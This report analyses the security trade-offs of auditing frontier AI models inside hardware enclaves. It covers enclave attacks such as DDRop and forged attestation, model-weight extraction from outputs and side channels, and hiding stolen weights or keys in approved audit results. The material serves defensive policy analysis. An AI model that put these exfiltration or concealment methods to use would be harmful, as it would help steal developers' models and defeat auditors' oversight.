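| Four or eight B200s, inference with adapted software | About 1.5% or 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
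| One B200, inference with standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B300, inference on several models | 13–28% | Yin and Wang |
| One H200, inference on a small model | 35–63% | Schambach and colleagues |

The lowest figures come from Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company with an interest in showing that the technology slows GPUs very little. But its tests also show why other figures are high. Sending one instruction to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. In a simplified model that sent 181 instructions for each step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long. When the software recorded the sequence and replayed it with one instruction, confidential mode made each step take only 1.04 times as long. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test by changing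 one setting.

These results fit Pour Demain's prototype, whose overhead rose to about a third when a tool for reading activations turned recording off. The 1 to 3% overhead figures are therefore realistic for an audit that only sends prompts, but an auditor who reads the model's internals should expect a larger slowdown until the tools improve.

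## By which routes could the weights leave, and how fast?

A large model is a lot of data to steal, so the speed of a leak matters. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill one terabyte, and the key that decrypts them is 32 bytes long. The auditor's secret test might have 2,000 questions of 500 bytes each, or one megabyte in total.

| Speed of the leak | One terabyte of weights | One megabyte of test questions | A 32-byte key |
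|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits per second | 12,700 years | 4.6 days | 13 seconds |
| 1 kilobyte per second | 32 years | 17 minutes | 0.03 seconds |
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | 1 second | Under a millisecond |

Song and colleagues measured the slowest speed, between two cooperating programs on neighbouring GPUs. At that speed, or even at a kilobyte per second, the model would be obsolete long before a thief had copied it. A leak of a megabyte per second would be more serious, because an audit can last 20 business days.

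Slow leaks therefore threaten the weights mainly when they expose the key to the encrypted weights file, since the host usually has that file already. Side-channel researchers are also better at stealing keys than anything else. For example, Hornetz and colleagues used TDXRay to recover an AES key as well as users' prompts, although they chose a version of AES whose table lookups were already known to leak.

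Slow leaks are a greater risk to the auditor than to the developer, because the test questions are so small that all of them could leak during an audit.

### Copying the whole model

A host that forces an enclave into debug mode, as Mior does on AMD chips and DDRop does on Intel's, can copy its memory in bulk. A terabyte is about 244 million pages of 4 kilobytes. Copying it would take just under three days at one millisecond per page, or 41 minutes at ten microseconds per page. The host also controls when the virtual machine runs, so even if copying were slow, it could pause the machine while the weights were loading and copy them then. If the software loads the model in small pieces, one pause won't capture everything, and searching the memory for keys would work better for the attacker.

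Forging an attestation can be even faster because the developer sends the attacker the key. Unmitigated Risk describes an Nvidia reference design in which a "key broker" service releases a model's decryption key after attestation succeeds. If a forged report passed the service's checks, the service would release the key, possibly with nobody at the developer watching for anything unusual. Decrypting the file at one gigabyte per second would then take about 17 minutes.

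The debug attack works only on the server that runs the audit, and only while the weights or their keys are in its memory. But it also exposes everything else in that memory, including the auditor's questions and any fine-tuned version of the model. Someone with a stolen attestation key can use any computer and can attack before the audit begins, but receives only what the developer sends. Both attacks are equally bad for the developer, because it can't take back a copied model, even if it replaces a stolen key.

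### Working out weights from side channels

Some researchers have tried to recover a model's weights from indirect signals, without reading them from memory. They have succeeded only on small models, and often only in part.

In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared ciphertexts on AMD servers, as CipherLeaks had done to steal keys. Each time the model wrote to an address again, they recorded a 1 if the ciphertext stayed the same and a 0 if it changed, producing a long string of bits for each run.

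This string doesn't contain the weights. The program loads them before the run starts. During the run, it writes intermediate results to memory. These depend on the weights but reveal them only partly. With a cryptographic key, part of the secret is often enough to find the rest. Recovering a neural network requires more accuracy, and Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing one to five of about ten million weights ruined a model.

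The attackers therefore trained a second neural network to turn the string of bits into weights for a substitute model that does the same job, instead of trying to recover the original weights. They trained this network on their own models, which did similar tasks, and then needed to observe as little as one run of the victim model.

The substitutes were 77% to 97% accurate in most tests, while the originals scored 90% to 98%. But most of the tasks were simple, such as sorting images into two categories, where guessing would score 50%. The hardest had ten categories. The originals were mostly image classifiers with millions of weights, thousands of times smaller than the trillion-parameter example. Yuan and colleagues tested one large transformer, but put only its attention layers in the enclave. They simulated the recordings for the other models because the tool they needed didn't yet work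 with AMD's current firmware.

The method would be hard to extend to a frontier language model, because the substitute would have to copy a great many skills, not just the narrow one of telling two kinds of image apart. A large model also does most of its calculations on a GPU, so most of its intermediate results never reach the main memory that the host is watching.

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes a more exact attack on models in Intel SGX. An activation function determines how strongly each artificial neuron responds, and some versions use different parts of memory depending on their input. By watching those memory accesses, the attackers recovered all the weights in a network's first layer with an average error below 1%, using 20 queries per input for each weight. Even if the method worked on every layer, a model with a trillion weights would require 20 trillion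 queries.

An attacker might also infer the weights from the chip's power consumption. The attacker guesses one weight, predicts how power use should vary if the guess is right, and compares the prediction with measurements from many runs. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) simulated this attack under ideal conditions, with no measurement noise. It compared the number of measurements needed to build a copy as accurate as the original model with the number needed to steal an AES key.

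| Target | Layers | Noise-free measurements needed |
|---|---|---|
| AES key | Not applicable | Fewer than 10 |
| Simple image classifier | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 image classifier | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 image classifier | 21 | More than 200,000 |

The number of measurements needed grew exponentially with the number of layers, while the number of weights made little difference. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million measurements.

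Rounding can hide a weight from the attacker. In a common 16-bit number format, the next number after 8 is 8.0078125. If the running total is 8 and the chip adds 0.001 or 0.003, it rounds the answer to 8 in both cases, so the attacker can't tell which weight produced it. A neural network also discards detail as it processes data, whereas a cipher scrambles its data more at each step. Data in the network's deeper layers therefore varies less from one input to the next, which gives the attacker less to compare.

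Qaiss and colleagues conclude that recovering a full set of exact weights under realistic conditions is still an open problem. They simulated small devices that an attacker can hold and measure, but there is no obvious reason recovering weights from a rack of server GPUs would be easier.

Side channels are much better at revealing a model's design than its weights. *DNN Latency Sequencing* describes stepping through SGX enclaves to learn the number and types of layers in a network.

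### What approved results reveal

No enclave prevents the weights from leaving through the auditor's own approved code. Trask and colleagues warn that untrusted code in an enclave could copy a user's data out of it. A code review should catch that, but it could miss data hidden in results that look legitimate.

An auditor's code could export activations as 16-bit numbers and replace the last four bits of each with bits from the weights. The activations would still look plausible, but a quarter of the exported data would be stolen weights. Much smaller results could carry the key that decrypts the weights. A score with four decimal places has 10,000 possible values, enough to encode about 13 bits, so 20 scores could carry a 256-bit key. The code would need to find the key in the enclave's memory, and someone outside would need the encrypted weights, which an auditor who hosts the server would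 have.

Even honest results say something about the model. How much depends on what the auditor exports.

**Output probabilities.** Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that these can reveal a model's final layer. A language model's last step turns a list of h internal numbers, g, into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = Wg

Here z is the list of scores, which the model converts into probabilities, and W is the weight matrix of the final layer. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but the model's width, h, is usually only a few thousand, so the scores can't vary freely. After slightly more than h different prompts, every new list of scores is a combination of earlier ones. An attacker who checks when this starts learns h. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, then gives W multiplied by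 an unknown h-by-h matrix.

Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layer of two of OpenAI's older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its whole final layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their programming interfaces to make the attack harder.

An auditor with grey-box access could receive the full list of probabilities and wouldn't need the workarounds that Carlini and colleagues used. For LLaMA 65B, with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the lists needed to extract the final layer would take up about 524 megabytes at two bytes per number. But that layer contains only 0.4% of the model's weights.

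Later work has refined the method but recovers little more of the model. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) gives an algorithm that also recovers the settings of the normalisation step just before the final layer. That step gives every internal vector roughly the same length, so the vectors lie roughly on a sphere, which W stretches into an ellipsoid. Khilar (2026) explains in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that fitting this ellipsoid determines W up to a rotation.

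Khilar also argues that outputs can't identify most of the weights below the final layer. In one toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in a matrix could change without affecting any output. But a thief doesn't need the exact weights if another set always gives the same outputs. The toy model may also overstate how many weights stay hidden, because its inputs used only 8 of its 64 dimensions and real inputs may use many more of a model's weights.

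**Activations** can reveal weights exactly, apart from rounding. Much of a language model consists of matrix multiplications, in which a layer multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W. An auditor who exports x and Wx for enough different inputs can solve for W with ordinary algebra. But the auditor has to export at least as many numbers as the matrix has weights, so copying a model this way is no faster than exporting the weights themselves, although it might look less suspicious.

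**Gradients.** Carlini and colleagues cite work by Milli and colleagues (2019), who used gradients to copy a small network almost bit for bit. Their network had two layers and a simple activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input. Its output is a sum of terms like this, one for each neuron:

a · max(0, w · x)

The neuron switches on when w · x rises above zero. At that point, the gradient with respect to the input changes by exactly a · w. Subtracting the gradient just before the switch from the gradient just after it therefore gives the neuron's weights, w, multiplied by a constant, a.

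Carlini and colleagues say that methods of this kind don't work on production language models, because these are far larger, have more complicated parts, accept only whole tokens as input and return outputs of limited precision. White-box access would weaken the last two obstacles, because an auditor could alter activations directly and see more precise numbers, but size and complexity would remain obstacles.

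**Fine-tuned adapters.** An adapter is a small set of extra weights that an auditor can train without changing the original model. A common design adds the product of two thin matrices to each of the model's large weight matrices. For a weight matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, thin matrices of 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192 would together contain 0.4% as many numbers. At that ratio, an adapter for the trillion-parameter model would be about 4 gigabytes.

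A genuine adapter reveals the shapes of the layers it modifies but very little about their weights. It is still dangerous if it undoes safety training, because anyone who later steals the model could use it. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2023 study that used adapters to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B. A fake adapter would be a good place to hide stolen weights, since a reviewer looking at 4 gigabytes of numbers can't easily tell whether training produced them.

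Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as medium when evaluators see only outputs and high when they can read a model's internals, including its weights, though they call these ratings indicative. In an enclave, the auditor's code may be able to read the weights, but the auditor gets only what the code exports. The restricted interface proposed in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* still has to be built and tested, so nobody knows how much information would get through.

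### What a limit of 100 megabytes a day would achieve

A developer could limit how much data leaves the enclave. At 100 megabytes a day, copying a one-terabyte model would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Over a 20-day audit, a thief could take at most 2 gigabytes, or 0.2% of the model. Such a limit is good protection against copying all the weights of a very large model.

It is weaker for smaller models. A model with ten billion one-byte parameters would take 100 days to export. A thief could also halve the time by compressing each weight to four bits first, with some loss of quality.

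More importantly, a competitor can benefit from a model without copying its weights, by training a new model to imitate its outputs. This is called distillation. According to Hurel and colleagues, OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this by sending OpenAI's models large numbers of automated queries. If a token takes up about four bytes of text, an audit that exports 100 megabytes a day could release 25 million tokens daily, or 500 million in 20 days.

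Anyone can already buy outputs from a public model, so an audit adds to this risk only if it provides something customers can't get. That might be an unreleased model, reasoning the developer normally hides, or answers from a version without safety training. Output probabilities would also help an attacker. Yuan and colleagues explain that imitating a classifier is much cheaper if the attacker sees its confidence in each possible answer, and that without those figures the cost approaches that of training a new model. The daily limit would restrict how many probabilities the auditor could export. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the full list for a single token takes 200 kilobytes, so the auditor could export only 500 lists a day. Exporting probabilities for only the most likely tokens would take far less space.

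Architectural secrets are even smaller. The number of layers, their widths and how the model divides work among its specialised sub-networks would fit in a few kilobytes. A white-box auditor may need to know most of this to write the tests. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several AI companies could pass on such knowledge unintentionally. The developer can limit what the enclave exports, but it has to rely on contracts and trust to stop the auditor's staff from sharing what they remember.

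## Do the known attacks justify refusing auditors enclave access?

The known attacks are a good reason for a developer to keep a dangerous model's weights off a server the auditor owns. They are a weak reason to refuse an enclave audit in a cloud that already serves the model, and hardly a reason at all to refuse one in the developer's own building, because the people best placed to attack the enclave there work for the developer.

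Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including people from frontier AI companies, for their RUSI report. They describe developers restricting access because of general security concerns, but name none that has refused an audit because researchers have broken enclaves. Any developer that follows the research could still give that reason, so it is worth testing.

### The case for refusal

A developer can't take back stolen weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also use the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

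If a thief publishes the weights, anyone can use them. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. An enclave should prevent that kind of leak unless an attack breaks its protections.

Researchers published at least ten serious attacks on Intel's or AMD's enclaves between September 2025 and November 2026. In the spring of 2026, even a fully patched AMD server was vulnerable to Mior, and current chips have no fix for TEE.fail or DDRop.

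States may have more advanced attacks than the published ones. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. RAND also warns against judging an attack by its price, because a state can develop a capability once and reuse it cheaply. If academics can build a cheap working interposer, an intelligence agency could have had a better one for years.

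An audit server also holds another copy of the weights to guard. RAND advises developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. The ways it lists to steal weights include finding a less secure copy, bribing or blackmailing someone with access, and exploiting access that the victim has approved. An audit could give attackers a chance to use any of these methods.

The best argument for refusal is based on RAND's standard for dangerous models, which calls for enclaves that protect against physical attacks, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Neither AMD nor Intel promises full protection against such attacks, so a developer can argue that today's enclaves fall short of a recognised standard without speculating about undiscovered flaws.

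### How well developers protect weights now

The same standard is hard for developers themselves to meet. RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers have already used against real computer systems. It then defined five levels of security. The table's example for level 5 follows Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND asks for |
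|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, never on staff devices |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, and software that lets them use the weights without copying them |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Enclaves "when available", and hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
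| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Experts who search for unknown flaws in everything that protects the weights |

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts frontier AI companies at roughly level 3, which is not meant to stop a state. No public audit confirms this, and some practices may have fallen below that level. In *Security*, an undated talk on protecting weights, Lisa Thiergart says researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, although she expected this to become rarer. A company that allows this doesn't meet level 2.

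Level 5 is a long way off. SecurityWeek quotes RAND's 2024 judgement that protecting internet-connected models from the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible", and reports that the necessary measures could take five years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for data centres at that level, is still in its first revision.

Known security failures at AI companies have mostly been more ordinary than an attack on an enclave. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access Anthropic had given a contractor. In 2025, US prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing information about the company's AI supercomputers.

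The contractor case supports both sides. A developer's secrets can be at risk even when no enclave is involved, but the weak point in this case was an outsider with approved access, as an auditor would be. Using a model without permission is much less serious than copying its weights, and an enclave is supposed to let an outsider do useful work without being able to copy the weights.

RAND doesn't ask for enclaves below level 4, so a company at level 3 may well serve its models from ordinary servers. If so, breaking an audit enclave in the same data centre would leave the weights about as exposed as they already are on those servers.

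This doesn't mean that poor security elsewhere excuses a risky audit. Suppose thieves have a chance b of stealing the weights in a given year by existing routes, and the audit gives them a separate chance a. The total risk is

1 − (1 − b)(1 − a)

so the audit adds a(1 − b). If b is 5% and a is 0.1%, the total rises from 5% to 5.095%. If b is 20%, the audit still adds 0.08 percentage points. Bad existing security hardly reduces the added risk.

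The risk from an audit depends on whether it gives somebody a new opportunity to attack. A cloud technician who can already reach a hundred servers holding the weights gains very little from access to one more, so *a* is close to zero for that person. Hosting the weights gives much more opportunity to an auditor who has never had physical access to them.

Refusing auditors white-box access keeps the weights safer but makes the audit less reliable. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. At the lowest, auditors work mainly through prompts for a few weeks and accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They can miss dangerous capabilities that are hard to draw out of a model, as well as anything the company deliberately conceals. Auditors need white-box access to reach the third level, at which they should detect most concealment.

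### Where developers rely on enclaves themselves

Some developers have endorsed using enclaves to protect their own models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose using them to run a model in a cloud without sharing it with the cloud company, and on a customer's premises without sharing it with the customer. Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, also tests models for AI companies.

Their paper assumes an attacker who controls everything outside the enclave. It lists side channels, physical attacks and stolen attestation keys among the technology's risks, and still recommends the design. However, it sets out design principles and does not describe how Anthropic serves Claude. It appeared in June 2025, before TEE.fail and DDRop. It covers only inference, not fine-tuning or research on a model's internals, so Anthropic could consistently support the paper and still hesitate over a white-box audit.

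Google has gone further by building a product around enclaves, Private AI Compute, which sends data from a user's phone to Google's servers for AI processing. The servers that handle the data along the way run in enclaves on AMD's SEV-SNP, and the model runs on Google's own AI chips. The security company NCC Group spent 100 person-days on the project. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that the design gives users strong protection against a rogue Google administrator, even one who controls the hypervisors on many servers.

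The design doesn't protect users from Google as a whole. Anderson and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because Google designs the hardware that processes the data and runs the system that decides which servers to trust. Their review also excluded the AMD platform, so it isn't evidence that SEV-SNP can withstand the attacks researchers have since published.

Private AI Compute protects users' data, not Google's weights, but Google relies on SEV-SNP in it to keep private messages and photos from its own staff. It would therefore be awkward for Google to argue that SEV-SNP can't keep an audit copy of a model from the same people. The product is not evidence that Google has the same confidence in enclaves on machines whose owner may be hostile.

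A closer comparison is Google's plan, announced in April 2025, to offer Gemini on customers' own premises, on Nvidia Blackwell servers with confidential computing. A bank or ministry that hosts the model has the same physical opportunities to attack the hardware as an auditor who hosts it. Once a developer has accepted that risk for paying customers, it would need a special reason to refuse an auditor the same model on the same terms. The comparison doesn't extend to a stronger, unreleased model or to a version without safeguards.

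### In the developer's building

The developer or one of its employees would most likely be the one to install an interposer in the developer's own data centre. The developer already has the weights. A dishonest employee might want to steal them, and RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a significant danger. But the same employee could look for the weights on the servers where the company trains and runs the model, which may not have enclaves.

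The remaining danger to the weights is that the auditor's code might hide stolen data in approved results. This is a reason to review the code and limit what leaves the enclave. The danger is unrelated to Mior or TEE.fail, and would be just as great if auditors ran the same code on an ordinary server.

The auditor has better grounds for refusing in this case, because the developer could use a known attack to read the test questions or forge a score.

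How much this matters depends on what the audit is for. At the two lower levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so a developer-hosted enclave is still useful for keeping the questions out of logs and training data. At the highest level, auditors have to rule out deliberate deception by a company with plenty of money and expertise, so they can't rely on an enclave that the company knows how to break.

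Enclave attacks therefore mainly endanger the auditor when the audit takes place on the developer's own premises. If the auditor understands the danger and still wants to go ahead, the attacks are not a good reason for the developer to refuse.

### In a cloud company's data centre

Many developers already sell their models through other companies' clouds, as Anthropic does with Claude through Amazon and Google. If the audit uses the same model in the same cloud, the cloud company's staff and any government with power over the company already have opportunities to steal the weights.

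An audit may add little to the risk of theft. Suppose a cloud company serves a model from 1,000 servers all year, or 365,000 server-days. An audit that uses one server for four weeks adds 28 server-days, about one for every 13,000. The added risk won't be exactly proportional, because a thief needs only one server and will choose the easiest. But an audit server with an enclave should rarely be the easiest unless the other servers are better protected.

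The audit server could be weaker than the ordinary servers in two ways. First, it runs the auditor's code, which the ordinary servers do not. Second, someone with a stolen attestation key could try to obtain the weights without entering the data centre, although the developer can reduce this danger by also using the cloud's normal account and network controls.

The comparison is less favourable for an unreleased model. Auditors often want to test a model before release, when the developer may still have every copy in its own buildings. Auditing it in the cloud would then give the cloud company's staff their first chance to steal it. The added risk is small if the developer trained the model in that cloud or plans to serve it there soon. If the developer intends never to let the model leave its own buildings, the added risk is considerable, and it would be better to run the audit in those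 buildings.

The attacks therefore justify refusing particular machines, but not cloud enclaves in general. For example, a developer has good reason to reject an SEV-SNP server that lacks AMD's fix for Mior. The developer could instead offer an Intel TDX server in the same kind of guarded data centre. TDX is no better against DDRop, but that attack requires physical access, and people with that access may already be able to reach other copies of the weights.

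### On the auditor's or a government's premises

On the auditor's premises, the physical attacks count in full. The auditor could use DDRop to copy the weights without needing an accomplice.

A broken enclave is also more damaging on the auditor's server, because it gives the weights to an organisation that was never supposed to have them. In a cloud that already serves the model, the weights may still be about as well protected as the other copies there.

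The developer could rely on contracts, background checks and the auditor's reputation. These offer some protection, and an auditor caught stealing a model would probably never work as an auditor again. But the developer would then be trusting mostly the auditor, not the enclave. If a model's theft would be a national security problem, a small non-profit's good intentions and locked server room are not enough.

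The answer is different for a less sensitive model. RAND's study leaves out models whose weights are not critical to protect, and notes that guarding copies of a model has no value once its developer has made it public. The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to an old model that is much weaker than ones anyone can download. A developer could test the procedure by letting an auditor host such a model, and would risk little.

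When the auditor is a government laboratory, the developer's main worry is the government itself. RAND observes that companies have a much harder time protecting weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power for cyber or physical operations at home. If the laboratory belongs to such a government and the developer is based in that country, the government may be able to get the weights even if the developer refuses the audit. An audit by a foreign government's laboratory, however, could give that government physical access that it would otherwise have to obtain by spying.

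A developer is justified in refusing auditors enclave access when the auditor or a foreign government would own the server and the developer would seriously try to keep a state from obtaining the model.

### What RUSI and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommend

Hurel and colleagues rate the dangers of different kinds of access. A "high" rating means that the access is a main way of carrying out an attack that would be much harder without it, and "medium" means that it helps significantly.

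| What the evaluator can do | Model theft | Manipulation of the model | Access that outlasts the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read outputs | Medium | Not rated | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | Not rated | Not rated |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High |
| Use the computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | High |

They consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, because an evaluator could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. An enclave audit avoids much of this danger if the evaluator changes only a temporary copy, which never reaches customers and which the enclave later destroys. Someone could still steal the altered copy, but a backdoor in it would not harm the original.

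The published ratings class the risk of theft as medium for access to the computers that run a model, and mention side channels. These ratings do not depend on who owns the server, and medium seems too low when the auditor owns it. Side channels are a poor way to extract weights, but attacks such as DDRop expose the enclave's whole memory and require control of the server. By the ratings' own definition, this would be a high risk.

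Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves as one protection against theft, alongside logging, personnel screening and contracts that require auditors to destroy data. They don't conclude that developers should refuse access. They argue against a "blanket restriction" and for matching the protections to the risks of each evaluation. Google supported their work, and they consulted experts from AI companies, so their conclusion doesn't only reflect the views of evaluators who want more access. But they considered only private evaluators, not government regulators, so their report gives little guidance on a government-owned server.

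*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends testing sensitive models in secure environments that keep the developer from watching or influencing the tests. It noted in January 2026 that enclave trials had used only small models not in commercial use. The Gemini pilot that August went further than those trials.

### Auditors inside the company

A developer that distrusts enclaves can instead let auditors examine the weights inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in November 2026 that would place evaluators inside AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how auditors could work under supervision at the company's offices, use monitored company computers, or examine confidential material in an isolated "clean room" of the kind buyers use to inspect a company before a merger.

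For continuous oversight, auditors could be based at the company with at least as much access to information as its employees. US regulators already do something similar at large banks and nuclear power plants.

This arrangement keeps the weights on the developer's machines and doesn't rely on an enclave to protect them. The auditors can use the same restricted software as the developer's researchers. Because they work inside the company, they can also interview staff, read internal decisions and check whether the model they are testing is the one in use. An enclave only runs code, so it can't help with most of this work.

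Auditors can't keep their tests secret as easily when they work on-site. If they type their questions into a monitored company computer, the developer can read the questions and might train the model on them. Auditors could still run their most sensitive tests in an enclave in the developer's building, but they would have to accept that the developer might be able to break it.

The developer also risks losing its techniques and design knowledge, as well as its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways outsiders might steal this knowledge from an AI company. Many of them involve people rather than computers. For example, someone can pick up a valuable idea from a conversation or by glancing at a screen.

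An AI company's methods can be very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. An auditor who spends months inside a company may learn more of its methods than one who works remotely and receives only approved results.

The risk is manageable for most audits. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing information so that few people know everything, and *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving different auditors different parts of the sensitive material. Companies already accept the same risk with employees, who also change jobs. Auditors who work for several competing developers need tighter restrictions.

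*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with a fair process for settling disputes. Under that rule, the attacks on enclaves would justify refusing to send a frontier model to the auditor's own server. They wouldn't justify refusing white-box access altogether, because the company could offer it on site, on machines it already trusts with the weights.

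## Which safeguards would change the answer?

Safeguards available to developers today would remove most of the remaining case for refusing an enclave audit in a cloud. They would not make it safe to keep a dangerous model on a server that the auditor controls. Making that safe would require either better memory hardware or having someone other than the auditor control the room where the server is kept.

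### Accepting only listed chips

Software that releases decryption keys normally accepts any genuine chip with current firmware, so a thief who extracts one chip's attestation key can pose as a server anywhere. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the software accept only specific processors in places known to be secure, and report that several blockchain projects are building this check.

For an audit, someone the developer trusts would visit the building, choose a server and request an attestation report from it. The manufacturer's certificate for the attestation key identifies the chip, so the developer can record that identity and refuse reports from any other chip. Someone who has stolen another chip's key can forge the contents of a report but can't change the certificate. The developer should also record the identities of the server's GPUs, so that nobody can substitute a report from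 a GPU elsewhere.

This costs one visit and a small change to the key-release software, plus another visit whenever a technician replaces a processor.

The list doesn't help if someone extracts the key from the listed chip itself. On Intel servers, the owner can at least guard against theft during shipping. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the Ritual employee's post, explains that a factory reset gives the platform a new identity, so a key stolen before the reset no longer matches the list. AMD's Milan chips can't change their root secret, so a developer should leave them off the list.

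### Proving where a server is

A developer renting from a large cloud may not know in advance which server it will get. It then needs proof that the server is in the cloud company's data centre, which ordinary attestation doesn't give. Google, for example, publishes the start-up firmware for its TDX virtual machines. According to the Ritual employee's post, anyone could run that firmware in a basement and get a report that looks as if it came from Google's cloud.

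| Approach | Who vouches for the server | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of Cloud | People who have checked the hardware | Only the basic level is in use |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | Whoever signs a statement naming the owner | Intel published a draft format in July |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a security chip in the server | Prototype on Google's cloud |
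| Azure's certificates | Microsoft | In use |

Data Center Execution Assurance, which Rezabek and colleagues designed, is the most thorough. It uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip that records which software a server started with. The cloud company issues a certificate for each TPM in its data centres. If the customer rents a whole physical server, the procedure works like this:

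1. As the server starts, an Intel feature records the hypervisor in the TPM, along with a software version of the TPM that serves the virtual machines.
2. The software TPM creates a signing key that works only while those records match the approved software.
3. The enclave puts a hash of the matching public key into its own attestation report.
4. The developer checks both reports, the match between them and the cloud company's certificate.

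An attacker might run the enclave in a basement and forward its TPM requests to a rented server in the real data centre. But that server would need altered software to accept the requests, and altered software can't use the signing key.

Rezabek and colleagues report little overhead and give a mathematical proof of security, but the proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware or forges a chip's signature. A developer worried about stolen attestation keys therefore still needs a chip list. The method doesn't yet work on AMD servers, because SEV-SNP doesn't measure software loaded after launch.

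*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a simpler endorsement, a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. The developer has to decide whose signatures to trust, and nobody can revoke an individual statement before it expires. Intel's tool makes each statement valid for five years by default, so a server could change owners in the second year and still have a valid statement from the old owner. Intel recommends shorter periods and a factory reset when a server is sold. The statement also doesn't give the server's location, so an auditor could truthfully endorse a server on its own premises.

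People have to do some of this work. Richardson (2025), in *Proof of Position for Auditor managed Endorsements*, points out that a device can't determine by itself where in a building it is, and proposes a format for statements by human inspectors. Proof of Cloud already relies on human witnesses, which would be slow for a whole cloud but is practical for one audit server.

None of these proofs protects the weights from the cloud company's own staff, or from a government that can give the company orders.

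### Controlling the rest of the server

ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) concludes that enclaves are not secure enough against a hostile administrator who makes targeted attacks. It advises customers who face that threat to avoid shared servers run by providers they can't trust, and to use enclaves as an extra layer on dedicated hardware.

Renting a whole server keeps other customers off the machine, which rules out attacks such as using one GPU to time activity on another. It may cost nothing extra, because a large model needs all the server's GPUs anyway. But a malicious host could secretly start a second virtual machine on a supposedly exclusive server, and the attackers in TDXploit and DDRop both used an enclave of their own.

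A better safeguard is to have a third party that the developer and the auditor both accept run the host, install the BIOS and hypervisor, and keep the administrator passwords. Nearly all the software attacks on Intel and AMD enclaves need control of the hypervisor, so neither the developer nor the auditor could carry them out, even on a server with an unpatched flaw. Both could use the TPM's records to check that the agreed software was running.

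This means paying an operator and waiting for it to fix whatever breaks. Both sides also have to trust the operator, and its software may have bugs that let a hacker in.

The operator must also be unable to slip code into the enclave. The Ritual employee's post describes BadAML, an attack in which the host gives the enclave's virtual machine hardware-description tables containing small programs. The virtual machine's kernel runs these programs, which can read its private memory. TDX firmware can include the tables in the measurement, but the developer needs approved values to check the measurement against, and Google doesn't publish signed ones.

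Giving control of the room and the host to different parties would help most when the enclave is on the auditor's premises. DDRop and TEE.fail require both physical access and control of the host. An auditor who controls only the room would need an accomplice or a way to take over the host from inside the room.

### Sealing and filming the rack

Someone can install a DDRop device in a few minutes and do the rest in software, so physical protection can't have gaps. It also has to start before the developer releases any key.

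Inspectors from both sides could open the server, check every memory slot for an interposer, and close the case with numbered seals. Cameras that both sides can watch would then film the rack until the audit ends. If anyone opened the case, a switch could cut the power, erasing the enclave's memory keys. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could similarly vouch for servers outside the cloud, using tamper-evident cases and records of intrusions.

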